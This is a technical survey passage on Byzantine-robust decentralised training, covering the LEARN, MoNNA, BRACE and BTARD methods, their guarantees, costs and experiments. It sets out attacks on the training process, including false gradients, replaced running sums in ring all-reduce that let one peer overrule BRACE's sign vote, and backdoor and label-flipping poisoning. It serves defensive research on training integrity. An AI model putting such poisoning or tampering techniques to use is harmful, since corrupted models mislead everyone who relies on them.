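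For large n and few Byzantine peers, MDA's averaging constant approaches 3f/h, where h = n − f is the number of honest peers. No asynchronous algorithm can do better than 2f/h. To see why, suppose seven of nine honest peers hold 0 and two hold 1. The one Byzantine peer also sends 0, and it delays one of the 1s. Each of the seven peers then receives eight 0s and a single 1. The 1 could have come from the Byzantine peer, with every honest peer holding 0, in which case 0 is the only correct output. So the seven must output 0, and agreement forces the other two towards 0. The honest mean is 2/9, so an output of 0 is off by 2f/h times the diameter of the honest values, which is 1.

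The other algorithm, RB-TM, combines the trimmed mean with reliable broadcast, which prevents honest peers from accepting different vectors from the same Byzantine peer. In the standard protocol, published by Bracha in 1987, every peer repeats what it received from the sender to all the others. With four peers, a vector passes only if three of them report it. Any two groups of three share at least two peers, at least one of whom is honest, and an honest peer reports only one vector per sender, so two different vectors cannot both pass. A further exchange of confirmations ensures that if one honest peer accepts a vector, all of them eventually do. In the opening example, the honest peers could accept either −10 or +10 from the Byzantine peer, but they would all accept the same value.

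Delays could still leave two peers with different sets of vectors. RB-TM limits the difference with a technique by Abraham, Amit and Dolev (2004), in which peers also report whose vectors they have received, and wait until any two honest peers are certain to have at least n − f vectors in common. Each peer then takes the trimmed mean, dropping the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate. One round shrinks the range of the honest peers' values in every coordinate to at most f/(n − 2f) of its previous size. With f = 1, that is one half for four peers and one eighth for ten. RB-TM works whenever n is at least 3f + 1.

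RB-TM's averaging constant, 4f/√h, is much worse than MDA's. Different honest peers can be extreme in different coordinates, so the ranges of all coordinates combined can be up to 2√h times the honest diameter. With 100 peers, 10 of them Byzantine, the constant is about 4.2, compared with 0.69 for MDA. RB-TM then guarantees only that the final gradient is at most about four times as long as the largest difference between honest gradients, which is a weak guarantee when peers hold different data.

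| | MDA | RB-TM |
|---|---|---|
| Peers needed, asynchronous network | 6f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Peers needed, synchronous network | 4f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Averaging constant, asynchronous | about 3f/h when f is small relative to n | 4f/√h |
| Computing time per round | exponential in n if f is a fixed share of n | low |
| Messages per round | one exchange of vectors | several, because peers repeat each other's vectors |

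### The one-third limit

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve averaging agreement in an asynchronous network when n is 3f or less. In a three-peer example, honest peer A holds 0, honest peer B holds 1, and Byzantine peer C delays all messages between them. C tells A that it holds 0 and tells B that it holds 1. As far as A can tell, B could be a Byzantine peer that has stopped responding, and both honest peers would then hold 0, so A must output 0. By the same reasoning, B must output 1, so the two never agree. Better filtering cannot help, because each honest peer has received consistent information.

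In a synchronous network, a peer can stop waiting after a fixed time and identify silent peers. MDA then receives all n vectors instead of n − f, and its contraction factor improves to 3f/(n − f), which is below 1 when there are at least 4f + 1 peers. RB-TM needs only 2f + 1 peers, so it can tolerate any Byzantine minority. The best possible averaging constant also improves, from 2f/h to f/h.

Synchrony alone is not enough to pass the one-third limit. Even if messages arrive on time, C can still send 0 to A and 1 to B. A then has the values 0, 1 and 0, while B has 0, 1 and 1. After trimming, A stays at 0 and B at 1, however often they repeat the exchange. With digital signatures, A and B can forward C's messages to each other and prove that C sent two different values. They can then treat C's input in the same way and reach the same result. The limit of 2f + 1 therefore requires both timely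 delivery and a broadcast that exposes or prevents conflicting messages. Without such a broadcast, the limit remains one third, and Gaucher and colleagues extend it to sparse networks. Some all-reduce designs also use signed broadcasts to prevent conflicting messages.

### What agreement costs

El-Mhamdi and colleagues built LEARN on the Garfield library and tested it on the Grid5000 cluster with image classifiers ranging from small networks to ResNet-50. They compared it with peer-to-peer training that averages all peers' updates. They configured all versions of LEARN for one Byzantine peer.

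With seven nodes training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LEARN followed nearly the same learning curve as plain averaging. In speed tests with ten nodes, the MDA version for identically distributed data was at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging, and the version for differently distributed data was nearly three times slower than that. RB-TM slowed training by slightly more than a factor of ten, and its version for differently distributed data was twice as slow as its version for identically distributed data. The slowdown was largest for small models, because plain averaging of a small model leaves most of the network's capacity unused, while LEARN's extra rounds congest it.

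The theory suggests why training needs so much more communication when the peers' data differs. With ten peers, one of them Byzantine, the paper's formula for MDA gives 2 rounds per iteration when the data is identical. When the data differs, the formula gives 14 rounds for the gradients and 2 for the models at iteration 1,000. In each round, every peer sends a full vector to all the others.

These experiments included no attackers, so they measure only the overhead of the protection. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the implementation was not optimised.

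### MoNNA: each peer trusts its own model

MDA treats a peer's own vector like any other, even though an honest peer's own vector is always honest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention a shortcut that uses this fact, in which each peer drops the f vectors furthest from its own and averages the rest. This avoids comparing every possible group of vectors, but their proof for it needs at least 7f + 1 peers.

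In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a complete training method called MoNNA, which combines nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA) with momentum. Each peer updates its running average of gradients, m, takes a local step θ − ηm, and sends the resulting model to every other peer. It waits for n − f − 1 models, drops the f furthest from its own, and averages the remaining n − 2f, including its own. It can run this exchange for K rounds before computing the next gradient. (In LEARN's guarantee, K is instead the difference between gradients.) Unlike LEARN, MoNNA does not need a separate agreement on gradients.

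A false model survives the filter only if the peer drops an honest model that is at least as far away. Suppose there are eleven peers, one of them Byzantine, and a peer at 1.0 receives honest values no more than 0.2 away. A false value then survives only if it lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and it has a weight of one ninth in the average. MoNNA also uses signed echo broadcast to stop a Byzantine peer from sending different models to different peers. Recipients sign what they received, and the sender must show enough matching signatures before anyone accepts its model.

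The analysis replaces the diameter with the consensus distance, the average squared distance of honest models from their mean. It requires each exchange to shrink the consensus distance to at most α times its previous value, with α below 1, and to shift the mean by a squared distance of at most λ times the previous consensus distance. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this property (α, λ)-reduction. If n is at least 11f, one round of NNA achieves it with α = 9.88f/(n − f) and λ = 9f/(n − f).

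Without momentum, this property leaves a permanent error that depends on both the gradient noise σ² and the heterogeneity ζ². Momentum makes the noise part vanish over time, as it does with a trusted server. The proof is harder without a server, because differences between models cause differences between momentum vectors, which push the models further apart. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a small enough step size keeps both under control. After T iterations, the expected squared gradient length at every honest peer's returned model is of order

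√(σ²(1 + f)/(nT)) + (f/n)·ζ².

The permanent term, (f/n)ζ², has the same order as the server's lower bound. Because of the other term, each peer must compute about 1 + f times as many gradients as in training without Byzantine peers. With 44 peers and f = 3, the noise falls as if only 11 peers were sharing the work. Karimireddy and colleagues conjectured that this overhead is unavoidable even with a server. Halving the target error multiplies the number of gradients by 4 for MoNNA and by 32 for LEARN.

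The order of the bound hides very large constants. At the limit of n = 11f, α is 0.988, so the proof guarantees that a round shrinks the consensus distance by only 1.2%. With this value, the full theorem gives a permanent error of about 33 million times ζ². With one Byzantine peer among 101, the error is still about 130 times ζ². The theorem shows how the error scales with f/n, but it is not useful for predicting a particular model's accuracy.

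MoNNA can also tolerate a Byzantine fraction close to one fifth. Each round multiplies the honest diameter by at most 3f/(n − 2f), which is below 1 when n > 5f. The proof then needs a number of rounds that grows with log n, and the gradient overhead becomes quadratic in f.

### MoNNA under attack

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested MoNNA on CIFAR-10 with 16 nodes, 3 of them Byzantine, and on MNIST with 26 nodes, 5 of them Byzantine. The honest nodes had somewhat different mixtures of image classes. The researchers had the Byzantine messages always arrive first to imitate the worst effect of delays. The attacks were ALIE, inner product manipulation, sign flipping and label flipping, and they ran every experiment with five random seeds.

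On CIFAR-10, MoNNA came close to the accuracy of ordinary training without attackers under all four attacks. SCC, a clipping rule for gossip from He and colleagues, did about as well under label flipping but much worse under the other three attacks. Under inner product manipulation and sign flipping, its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing with ten classes. LEARN ended at around 10% under every attack, although each node computed 2,001,000 gradients, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. BRIDGE, which filters each coordinate separately, also ended at around 10% under every attack.

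Momentum probably explains part of this gap, since MoNNA and SCC used it and the other two did not. LEARN with MDA also has no guarantee in this setting, because tolerating three Byzantine nodes would require at least 19 nodes in total. The results are still the first test of LEARN under attack, and they show that a proof of eventual convergence does not ensure useful accuracy after 2,000 iterations.

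MoNNA's experiments also go beyond what its proof covers. All runs used one round per iteration, for which the proof holds with at most one Byzantine node among 16, or two among 26. With 3 among 16, it requires more than 20 rounds. The method may be much more robust than its proof suggests, or the four attacks tested may be weaker than the worst case. None of them was designed to exploit how NNA centres on each peer's own model.

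MoNNA removes most of LEARN's extra gradients and rounds, but every peer still sends its full model to every other peer. With 16 nodes and a model of M bytes, each peer sends 15M bytes per round, not counting signatures and confirmations, compared with about 1.9M in ordinary all-reduce. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge this high communication overhead and plan to reduce it by using sparser networks or letting only some peers take part at a time.

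## Ring all-reduce: one corrupted peer, and the sign vote of BRACE

In ring all-reduce, peers avoid sending full models to every other peer by adding their gradients together as they pass them along, so most messages contain sums. Most rules for robust aggregation need the individual gradients, which these sums do not reveal.

### How a sum travels round the ring

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, illustrate the procedure with three peers and a model with three parameters. The peers hold the gradients

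g₁ = [5, 2, −10], g₂ = [8, −4, 7], g₃ = [9, 3, 8],

whose sum is [22, 1, 5]. Peer 1 sends only to peer 2, peer 2 only to peer 3, and peer 3 only to peer 1. With three peers there are three blocks, so here each block is a single number.

In the reduce phase, each block starts at a different peer, and every peer it reaches adds its own value. Block 3 starts at peer 3 with the value 8. Peer 1 adds −10 and passes on −2, and peer 2 adds 7 to get the finished sum, 5. After n − 1 steps, each peer holds one finished block. In the share phase, the finished blocks travel round the ring unchanged for another n − 1 steps.

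| Step | Peer 1 → peer 2 | Peer 2 → peer 3 | Peer 3 → peer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce, step 1 | 5 (block 1) | −4 (block 2) | 8 (block 3) |
| Reduce, step 2 | −2 (block 3) | 13 (block 1) | −1 (block 2) |
| Share, step 1 | 1 (block 2) | 5 (block 3) | 22 (block 1) |
| Share, step 2 | 22 (block 1) | 1 (block 2) | 5 (block 3) |

Each peer then divides the sum by three and updates its own copy of the model.

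With 100 peers and 32-bit numbers, each peer sends about 63 bits per parameter in a round, while a single server would receive 3,200. Total traffic is almost the same in both designs, because the peers together send 6,336 bits per parameter, and the server receives 3,200 and sends 3,200. *How to Train your DNN* (Chang, Bottini and colleagues, 2020) simulated the training of image classifiers and found that replacing the parameter server with methods such as ring all-reduce typically saved more time than keeping the server and upgrading the network. However, the ring needs 2(n − 1) sequential steps, or 198 with 100 peers. Every block also passes through every peer, so one peer that stops sending holds up the whole round.

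Now suppose peer 1 is Byzantine and changes its −10 to −200. It sends 8 − 200 = −192 to peer 2, which adds 7, and the final sum is [22, 1, −185]. The third coordinate's mean changes from about 1.7 to about −61.7, so the peers move that parameter in the wrong direction and 37 times as far as they should. Peer 2 cannot tell from the −192 whether peer 1 or peer 3 contributed the extreme value.

### Why robust rules do not reduce to running sums

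A trusted server would receive the values −200, 7 and 8, and both the median and the trimmed mean would be 7. Peer 2, which finishes this block in the ring, can compute neither because it has only its own value, 7, and the running sum of the other two, −192. That sum could come from 8 and −200, which would give a median of 7, or from −96 and −96, which would give a median of −96.

Addition works in a ring because each peer needs only the running sum, one number per coordinate, to add its own values. For the trimmed mean, the peers would also have to pass on the f largest and f smallest values, since nobody knows which values are extreme until the last peer has contributed. With 100 peers and f = 20, that is up to 41 numbers per coordinate instead of one. The median trims everything except the middle, so the peers would have to pass on essentially the complete list. A Byzantine peer could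 also alter any such list before passing it on.

Krum compares complete vectors, so peers cannot apply it to running sums, each of which covers one block and mixes several peers' values. Peers cannot run Krum in stages either, passing on only the vectors that have survived so far. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) gives a counterexample for multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors. Given six random vectors of 200 numbers each and f = 1, multi-Krum selects three. Applying it first to five of the vectors, and then to the two survivors and the sixth, leaves a different three.

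Centred clipping does reduce to a sum. All peers know the reference point v, so each can shorten its own difference x_i − v to length τ, and the ring can add up the results. However, a Byzantine peer can skip the clipping, and the others cannot measure the length of its contribution from the running sums.

The peers could instead send complete gradients round the ring without adding them, and each peer could then apply any aggregation rule. With n peers and a gradient of M bytes, each peer would send (n − 1)M bytes, which is n/2 times the 2(n − 1)M/n bytes it sends in ring all-reduce. With 100 peers and a model of one billion 4-byte parameters, each peer would send 396 GB per step instead of about 8 GB. Each peer would also have to store or process 100 complete gradients.

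Even then, honest peers may reach different results. A Byzantine relay may alter the gradients it forwards, and a rounding difference between two machines can change which vectors Krum selects when two scores are almost equal. If two candidate vectors lie Δ apart and multi-Krum averages m vectors, the two results differ by Δ/m, however small the rounding difference. Gillespie's method has peers exchange signed gradients until all of them hold the same set, exclude any peer that has signed two different gradients for the same round, and apply multi-Krum in exact integer arithmetic. In a test with ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, the honest nodes' results were identical byte for byte. The method guarantees this agreement but does not make multi-Krum more accurate, and every peer must still receive every full vector.

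### False gradients, replaced sums and altered results

When peer 1 changes −10 to −200, it sends a false gradient but otherwise follows the protocol. The same attack is possible against a server, but the attacker has more information in a ring. Blanchard and colleagues proved that one node can force a weighted sum to any value if it knows the other vectors. In a ring, the peer that finishes a block receives the sum of all the other peers' values for that block, which is enough to force the result.

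A Byzantine peer can also replace the running sum. For block 2, peer 1 receives −1 from peer 3 and should add its own value, 2. It can instead discard the −1 and announce a total of 6, which erases the contributions of peers 2 and 3. With plain averaging, this attack is no stronger than sending a false gradient, because peer 1 could get the same total by claiming that its own value was 7. If a rule limits what each peer may contribute, replacing the sum is stronger, because it can cancel many honest contributions at once.

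In the share phase, a Byzantine peer can alter a finished block, which leaves honest peers with different models. Peer 3 sends the finished value 22 to peer 1, which should forward it to peer 2. If peer 1 forwards 52 instead, peer 2 uses [52, 1, 5] while peer 3 uses [22, 1, 5]. With a step size of 0.1, their copies of the first parameter then differ by 1. Later honest rounds do not close this gap because ring all-reduce exchanges only gradients, so both copies move by the same amount. ByzSGD and LEARN avoid this problem by also exchanging models.

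Faulty hardware can have similar effects. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that local hardware faults that escape normal error detection can cause brief spikes in the loss and lasting divergence of the parameters. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes periodically comparing hashes, short fingerprints of the weights, to confirm that all copies of a model are identical. These checks mainly catch errors from defective GPUs, but they have also exposed bugs in the communication code.

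Comparing hashes would reveal an altered block in a peer-to-peer run too, if honest peers exchange the hashes directly and not through the Byzantine peer. It would not reveal a false gradient or a sum replaced during the reduce phase, because both leave all copies identical.

### BRACE: one vote per parameter

Fang and colleagues proposed BRACE, short for Byzantine-robust ring-all-reduce, which limits each peer to one vote on the direction each parameter should move. They call it the first Byzantine-robust method for ring all-reduce in federated learning, where participants train together without sharing their data. Yerrapragada (2021), in *Distributed Robust Learning*, had already studied ring all-reduce with Krum and the related rules Brute and Bulyan.

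BRACE has four phases:

1. In *quantisation*, each peer replaces every number in its gradient with its sign, +1 or −1.
2. In *share-reduce*, the ring adds up the signs block by block.
3. In *consensus*, the peer that holds a finished block compares each sum with a threshold λ. It replaces the sum with +1 if it is greater than λ, and with −1 otherwise.
4. In *share-only*, the results travel round the ring, with one bit per parameter.

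Every peer then lowers each parameter by the step size if the result is +1 and raises it by the same amount if the result is −1. In the example with three peers, the signs are [1, 1, −1], [1, −1, 1] and [1, 1, 1], and their sum is [3, 1, 1]. Changing −10 to −200 has no effect because both have the sign −1.

BRACE also roughly halves the traffic. For a model with d parameters and m bits per number, each peer sends d(n − 1)(m + 1)/n bits. With 100 peers and m = 32, that is about 33 bits per parameter, compared with 63 in an ordinary ring. The formula includes m bits for each running sum, but a sum of at most 99 signs fits into 7 bits, so a more compact encoding could reduce the traffic to about 8 bits per parameter.

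Sign voting comes from signSGD, an earlier server method in which the majority decides. Fang and colleagues note that signSGD could also run on a ring with the same communication overhead as BRACE. BRACE adds the threshold, which they describe as requiring stronger agreement before a vote counts, but the formula requires it only for +1. With 100 peers and λ = 5, +1 needs at least 53 votes while −1 needs only 48, so a majority of 52 to 48 in favour of +1 produces −1.

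The small example shows the same bias. Fang and colleagues use λ = 2 in their illustration, which turns the sums [3, 1, 1] into [1, −1, −1], although the original gradients have a positive sum in every coordinate. A symmetric rule could leave a parameter unchanged when neither side has a clear majority.

Sign votes also discard the size of the gradients. If 60 honest peers have a gradient of +0.1 and 40 have −1, their mean is −0.34, but the vote total is +20, so BRACE moves the parameter in the wrong direction even without an attacker. The permanent error in the server guarantee disappears when no peer is Byzantine, but BRACE has no such guarantee.

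### How BRACE performed

Fang and colleagues tested BRACE with 100 peers, 20 of them malicious, and λ = 5. They trained a small convolutional network for 300 rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and ResNet-20 for 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. The peers held different mixtures of image classes. The eight attacks included label flipping, random gradients, attacks designed against Krum and the trimmed mean, and an adaptive one designed against BRACE. The other robust methods they compared used a trusted server.

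| Test error (%) | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ring | 19 | 61 | 24 | 89 |
| Krum | 21 | 90 | 26 | 62 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 23 | 42 | 26 | 44 |
| Trimmed mean | 23 | 35 | 25 | 53 |
| signSGD | 19 | 31 | 24 | 38 |
| BRACE | 19 | 19 | 24 | 26 |

"Worst attack" is the highest error under any of the eight attacks, so the attack can differ between methods. One of the eight was a backdoor attack, which trains the model to misclassify images that contain a chosen trigger. Against the ordinary ring, it succeeded 94% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 89% on CIFAR-10, compared with only 3% and 2% against BRACE.

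In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, using the attack designed against the trimmed mean, BRACE withstood up to 40% malicious peers but failed at 45%, a fraction Fang and colleagues consider impractically large. The failure is consistent with the voting rule. If 40 of 100 peers are malicious and all vote −1, 53 of the 60 honest peers must vote +1 for the result to be +1. With 45 malicious peers, 53 of the 55 honest peers must do so, and almost any disagreement among them lets the attackers win.

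BRACE's advantage over signSGD is harder to explain. With 100 non-zero votes and λ = 5, the two methods' outputs can differ only when 50 to 52 votes are positive. Yet under the attack designed against the trimmed mean, the error on CIFAR-10 was 25% with BRACE and 38% with signSGD. Fang and colleagues credit BRACE's stronger consensus requirement, but BRACE always chooses −1 in these close votes. They report one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs.

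### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem for BRACE assumes a smooth loss and requires the sum of the votes to exceed λ with a probability of more than one half, for every parameter. It then bounds the average length of the gradient over T rounds by

F₀/(ηT) + Lη²/2,

with step size η, smoothness constant L and initial loss gap F₀. The bound contains neither the number of malicious peers nor the heterogeneity of the data. Any harm they do has to enter through the assumption about the vote.

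That assumption is very restrictive, because a total that exceeds λ always gives a result of +1. Suppose a parameter is too low, so its gradient is negative, and all 100 peers correctly vote −1. The total of −100 does not exceed λ, so a unanimous and correct vote violates the assumption. The theorem therefore covers only training in which the vote on every parameter is usually +1, so every parameter mostly decreases.

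The bound also needs correcting. The proof treats the length of each update as η, but an update that changes each of d parameters by η has length η√d. The last step also leaves in an extra factor of η. Correcting both errors makes the second term at least Lηd/2, which grows with the size of the model. The O(1/T) rate that Fang and colleagues claim applies only to the first term, because the second does not shrink over time at a fixed step size. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for BRACE than the theorem is.

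### How one peer can overrule the vote

Fang and colleagues consider only attackers that change their gradients before the round and then follow every communication step correctly. This fits a peer with poisoned data, but a Byzantine node may send anything, and neither the theorem nor the experiments cover a peer that tampers with the ring.

Suppose a block passes through five peers, and the first four vote +1. Peer 5 is Byzantine and receives a running sum of +4. Voting −1 would only reduce the total to +3, but peer 5 can instead discard the running sum and report −5. Checking whether the total is possible would not catch this, because five votes can add up to −5. With λ = 2, the false total changes the result from +1 to −1. In BRACE, peer 5 also applies the threshold and shares only the result, so the other peers would not see the −5.

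The attack does not require the last position. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, extends the example to the size of BRACE's experiments. A Byzantine peer in position k can pass on −k, the lowest total that k votes can produce. If all n − k later peers vote +1, the final total is −k + (n − k) = n − 2k. With 100 peers and λ = 5, the result is −1 whenever k is at least 48.

Each peer occupies every position once, each time for a different block. One Byzantine peer can therefore force −1 in 53 of the 100 blocks, more than half of the model, even if all 99 other peers vote +1. If they all vote −1, it can force +1 in 48 blocks. Two colluding peers on opposite sides of the ring can force −1 in every block. All these false sums would pass the range check, and without a check, a single peer could control every block. BRACE's tests included 20 malicious peers but did not allow any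 of them to send false sums.

### Enforcing faithful relaying

Fang and colleagues suggest using an integrity assurance framework to make peers follow the protocol, and cite NVIDIA FLARE, a software platform for federated learning. A trusted execution environment can provide a stronger barrier, because it uses hardware to isolate a program so that even the machine's owner should be unable to change it. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examines ring all-reduce between GPUs protected in this way. Every transfer in both phases requires encryption and authentication, which add significant overhead. Encryption alone would not stop a Byzantine peer, because the peer needs the keys to take part. The protection depends on the hardware keeping the peer's owner from changing the program, and it does not prevent training on false data.

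Cryptography can check a sum without trusting whoever added it up. In the schemes surveyed in *SoK* (2024), each participant publishes a homomorphic hash or commitment of its vector, and combining these gives the hash or commitment of the sum. If the hash of x were 2ˣ, for example, the hashes of 5, 8 and 9 would multiply to 2²², which confirms the total of 22. Real schemes use arithmetic that makes it very hard to find a false total with the same hash. Hashing takes more computation as the model grows, and combining the hashes takes more as the number of participants grows. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) describes newer versions that spread this work over several rounds by checking them together. These schemes were designed for servers, but the same check could expose a replaced sum or an altered result in a ring.

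For BRACE, each peer would also have to prove that its hidden vote was +1 or −1. Otherwise, it could commit to −9 and still pass the check on the total. The peers would also need to share the full totals, because the one-bit results do not contain enough information to check. A failed check would still show only that someone had tampered with the block.

An older paper, *Secure Hierarchical In-Network Aggregation in Sensor Networks*, deals with a similar problem in networks whose nodes combine readings as they pass them along. Its algorithm is guaranteed to detect any tampering that changes the result by more than the compromised nodes could by reporting false readings. A ring would need the same property to limit each Byzantine peer to its own vote.

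Statistical checks add less overhead but are weaker. *SENTINEL* (2026) addresses pipeline-parallel training, in which each machine computes some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. It compares these results and their gradients with running averages of earlier ones, and flags unusual deviations. In a ring, such a check might catch −192 among values near 10, but it would have more trouble with a false vote total that could plausibly come from honest peers.

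In butterfly all-reduce, everyone sends each block directly to the peer that combines it, so no running sums pass from peer to peer. In *Agora* (2026), an open training system, only machines run by the operator, Pluralis, combine the blocks. The stated reason is reliability, since a contributor that quit mid-round would leave its part of the model unaveraged. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) instead lets ordinary peers combine the blocks and has other peers check their work.

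## Butterfly all-reduce with random audits: BTARD

In butterfly all-reduce, peer 3 receives the third block of every peer's gradient as separate vectors, not as a running sum, so it can apply any robust aggregation rule to that block. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, by Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, uses this in Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), which clips the vectors within each block. Randomly chosen peers also recompute other peers' gradients, and honest peers ban anyone whose gradient was false.

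### Applying a rule block by block

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean give the same result whether they are applied block by block or to whole vectors, because they treat each coordinate separately. Krum can give a different result, because it might select peer 1's first block and peer 4's second block, which would combine into a gradient that no peer had submitted.

Splitting the vector into blocks also changes the effect of clipping. Suppose a server with 16 nodes clips differences to length 4. A difference of length 4 spread evenly over 16 blocks has length 1 in each, so the equivalent clipping radius for a block is 1. A Byzantine peer can then shift each block by at most 1/16 per clipping step and the whole vector by at most 4/16, the same as with the server. However, an honest peer whose difference of length 4 falls entirely in one block now loses three quarters of it.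 Gorbunov and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that each block's share of the gradient noise is proportional to its share of the coordinates. They show that this assumption is unnecessary if peers assign coordinates to blocks at random.

More importantly, a Byzantine peer now computes the result for its own block and can announce any result. With 7 Byzantine peers out of 16, this affects 44% of the model. The honest peers need a way to check a clipped average without receiving all the vectors that went into it.

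### Centred clipping as an equation

Centred clipping has converged when the clipped differences from its reference point cancel out. In the earlier example, with values of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100 and a radius τ of 0.5, this happens at 0.875. The clipped differences are then 0.125, 0.225, 0.025, 0.125 and −0.5, which add up to zero. In general, the result x̂ for vectors g_i satisfies

Σ_i (g_i − x̂) · min(1, τ/‖g_i − x̂‖) = 0.

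BTARD uses this equation to check the peer that did the clipping. A very large τ turns the result into the mean, and a very small one turns it into the geometric median.

A small clipping radius τ distorts the honest average, because honest vectors sometimes lie far from the reference point, while a large one lets attackers shift the average further. If all honest vectors lay within a distance ρ of the reference point, clipping at ρ would leave them unchanged and limit the Byzantine shift to δρ. The theory instead uses a radius of order ρ/√δ, which is larger when there are fewer attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that each clipping step multiplies the part of their error bound that depends on the starting point by 9.7δ. This factor is about 0.1 with 1% Byzantine nodes and 0.97 with 10%, so with 10% that part of the bound shrinks very slowly.

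In their tests with a server, a single step was often enough, and accuracy was stable for τ between 0.1 and 1,000. BTARD instead repeats the step until the result converges. The equation holds only at convergence, and stopping earlier reduced accuracy in tests by Gorbunov and colleagues.

Convergence also removes a weakness of the server version, which clips around the previous round's aggregate. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows that an attacker who knows this reference point can construct false vectors near it that escape clipping. After convergence, the result normally doesn't depend on the starting point. But an attacker can still send vectors within τ of the expected result, which clipping leaves unchanged.

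### One training step

Each step of BTARD proceeds as follows:

1. A public random seed tells each peer which training examples to use, and the peer computes its gradient on them.
2. Each peer splits its gradient into n blocks and publishes a hash of each. It then sends one block to each peer, and the recipient checks the block against its hash.
3. Each peer applies centred clipping to the blocks it has received. It publishes a hash of the result and then sends the result to everybody.
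4. The peers jointly draw a random number, which determines a random direction z.
5. For every block, each peer publishes the inner product of z with its own clipped difference from the result. These numbers must add up to zero.
6. The peers update the model. The random number also selects m validators and m peers for them to audit, one each.

The peers publish hashes and inner products by gossip broadcast, which relays each message through the network until every peer has it. They sign all messages, and honest peers ban any peer that signs two contradictory ones.

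With the inner products in step 5, peers can check the clipping equation without getting every other peer's complete gradient. If the equation holds, its inner product with any direction is zero, and if it doesn't, a random direction gives zero with probability zero. One number per peer and block is therefore enough, at least in exact arithmetic. The peer that combines a block has to publish the hash of the result before anybody knows z. Otherwise it could add an error at right angles to z, and the check would miss it.

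Suppose five peers compute 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Peers 4 and 5 are Byzantine, and peer 4 combines the block. The correct result is 1.0, but peer 4 announces 0.9. The differences from 0.9 are 0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5 instead of zero and so reveal the error. With a single parameter, the random direction can only be up or down, so the peers effectively report the differences themselves. Peer 5 can hide the error by reporting −0.4 instead of 0.1, which makes the total zero. Only peer 4 received peer 5's value, so no honest peer notices yet.

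BTARD also limits how large such a hidden error can be. Peers publish the distance between their own block and the announced result, and if more than half of them report a distance above a set limit, all peers check how that block was combined. This demanding check rarely happens when all peers are honest. Gorbunov and colleagues show that with at least 170 active peers, the probability of the check in any step is then at most about 3/n.

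### The random draw and the audits

An attacker who could predict the audits would cheat only when safe, so no single peer may control the random number. Each peer chooses a random string and publishes a hash of it, together with its identity and some extra random data. Once all the hashes are published, the peers reveal their strings and combine them with bitwise exclusive-or. One honest peer's string is enough to make the result unpredictable. A Byzantine peer could wait for the others to reveal their strings, compute the result, and refuse to reveal its own string if the result is unfavorable. The honest peers then ban it and repeat the draw.

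A validator recomputes the audited peer's gradient from the public seed and compares the result with the published hashes and inner products. In the example, auditing peer 5 shows that it should have reported 0.1 instead of −0.4. This also exposes peer 4, which had peer 5's value and should have objected, so the honest peers ban both.

Byzantine validators can approve everything, so an attacker escapes if its validator is also Byzantine. With 7 Byzantine peers out of 16 and one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator audits a particular attacker is 1/16 × 9/15, or 3.75%, so an attacker could cheat about 27 times on average before being caught. The convergence proof instead uses n/m, which is 16 here, because it leaves out the chance of a Byzantine validator. Leaving it out changes the bound only by a constant factor.

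Random sampling can also keep checks cheap when untrusted machines generate text instead of gradients, as in *INTELLECT-2* (2025).

### Accusations and mutual elimination

A validator that finds a discrepancy publishes an accusation. All peers then recompute the accused peer's gradient and compare it with the hashes. If the accusation is correct, they ban the accused, and otherwise they ban the accuser. This takes a lot of compute, but every accusation removes at least one Byzantine peer, so attackers can slow training with false accusations only a limited number of times.

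Some violations leave no public evidence. If peer 5 sends nothing to peer 2, the others cannot tell whether peer 5 is withholding its block or peer 2 is lying. BTARD lets any peer remove another without proof, but the peer that does so must also leave. If honest peers use this only against real violations, each elimination removes at least one Byzantine peer and at most one honest one. With 7 Byzantine peers out of 16, one elimination leaves at most 6 out of 14, so the Byzantine share falls from 43.8% to at most 42.9%.

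The rule keeps honest peers in the majority, but training can still lose much of its computing power. Seven Byzantine peers could each eliminate one of the nine honest peers, leaving only two to finish training.

Gorbunov and colleagues divide attacks into four types, and each meets a different part of the protocol.

| Attack | Limit on the damage | How honest peers remove the attacker |
|---|---|---|
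| False gradient | Clipping | A validator recomputes the gradient |
| False result for a block | The limit on distances from the result | The inner products do not add up to zero, or a validator finds the false one that hid the error |
| False accusation, or approval without checking | Everybody recomputes the accused peer's gradient; random choice of validators | A false accuser is banned; a validator that approves without checking may go unnoticed |
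| Broken protocol, such as silence or data that does not match its hash | Signed messages and published hashes | An immediate ban if everybody can see the violation, otherwise mutual elimination |

### What the checks cost

For a model with d parameters, each of n peers transfers data of order d + n² per step. The d term comes from ordinary butterfly all-reduce. The n² term comes from the hashes and inner products, since each peer publishes about n of each and every peer receives them all. With 1,000 peers, there are about a million inner products, which is small compared with a model of a billion parameters. Total traffic is therefore close to that of ordinary all-reduce, or about an eighth of MoNNA's with 16 peers.

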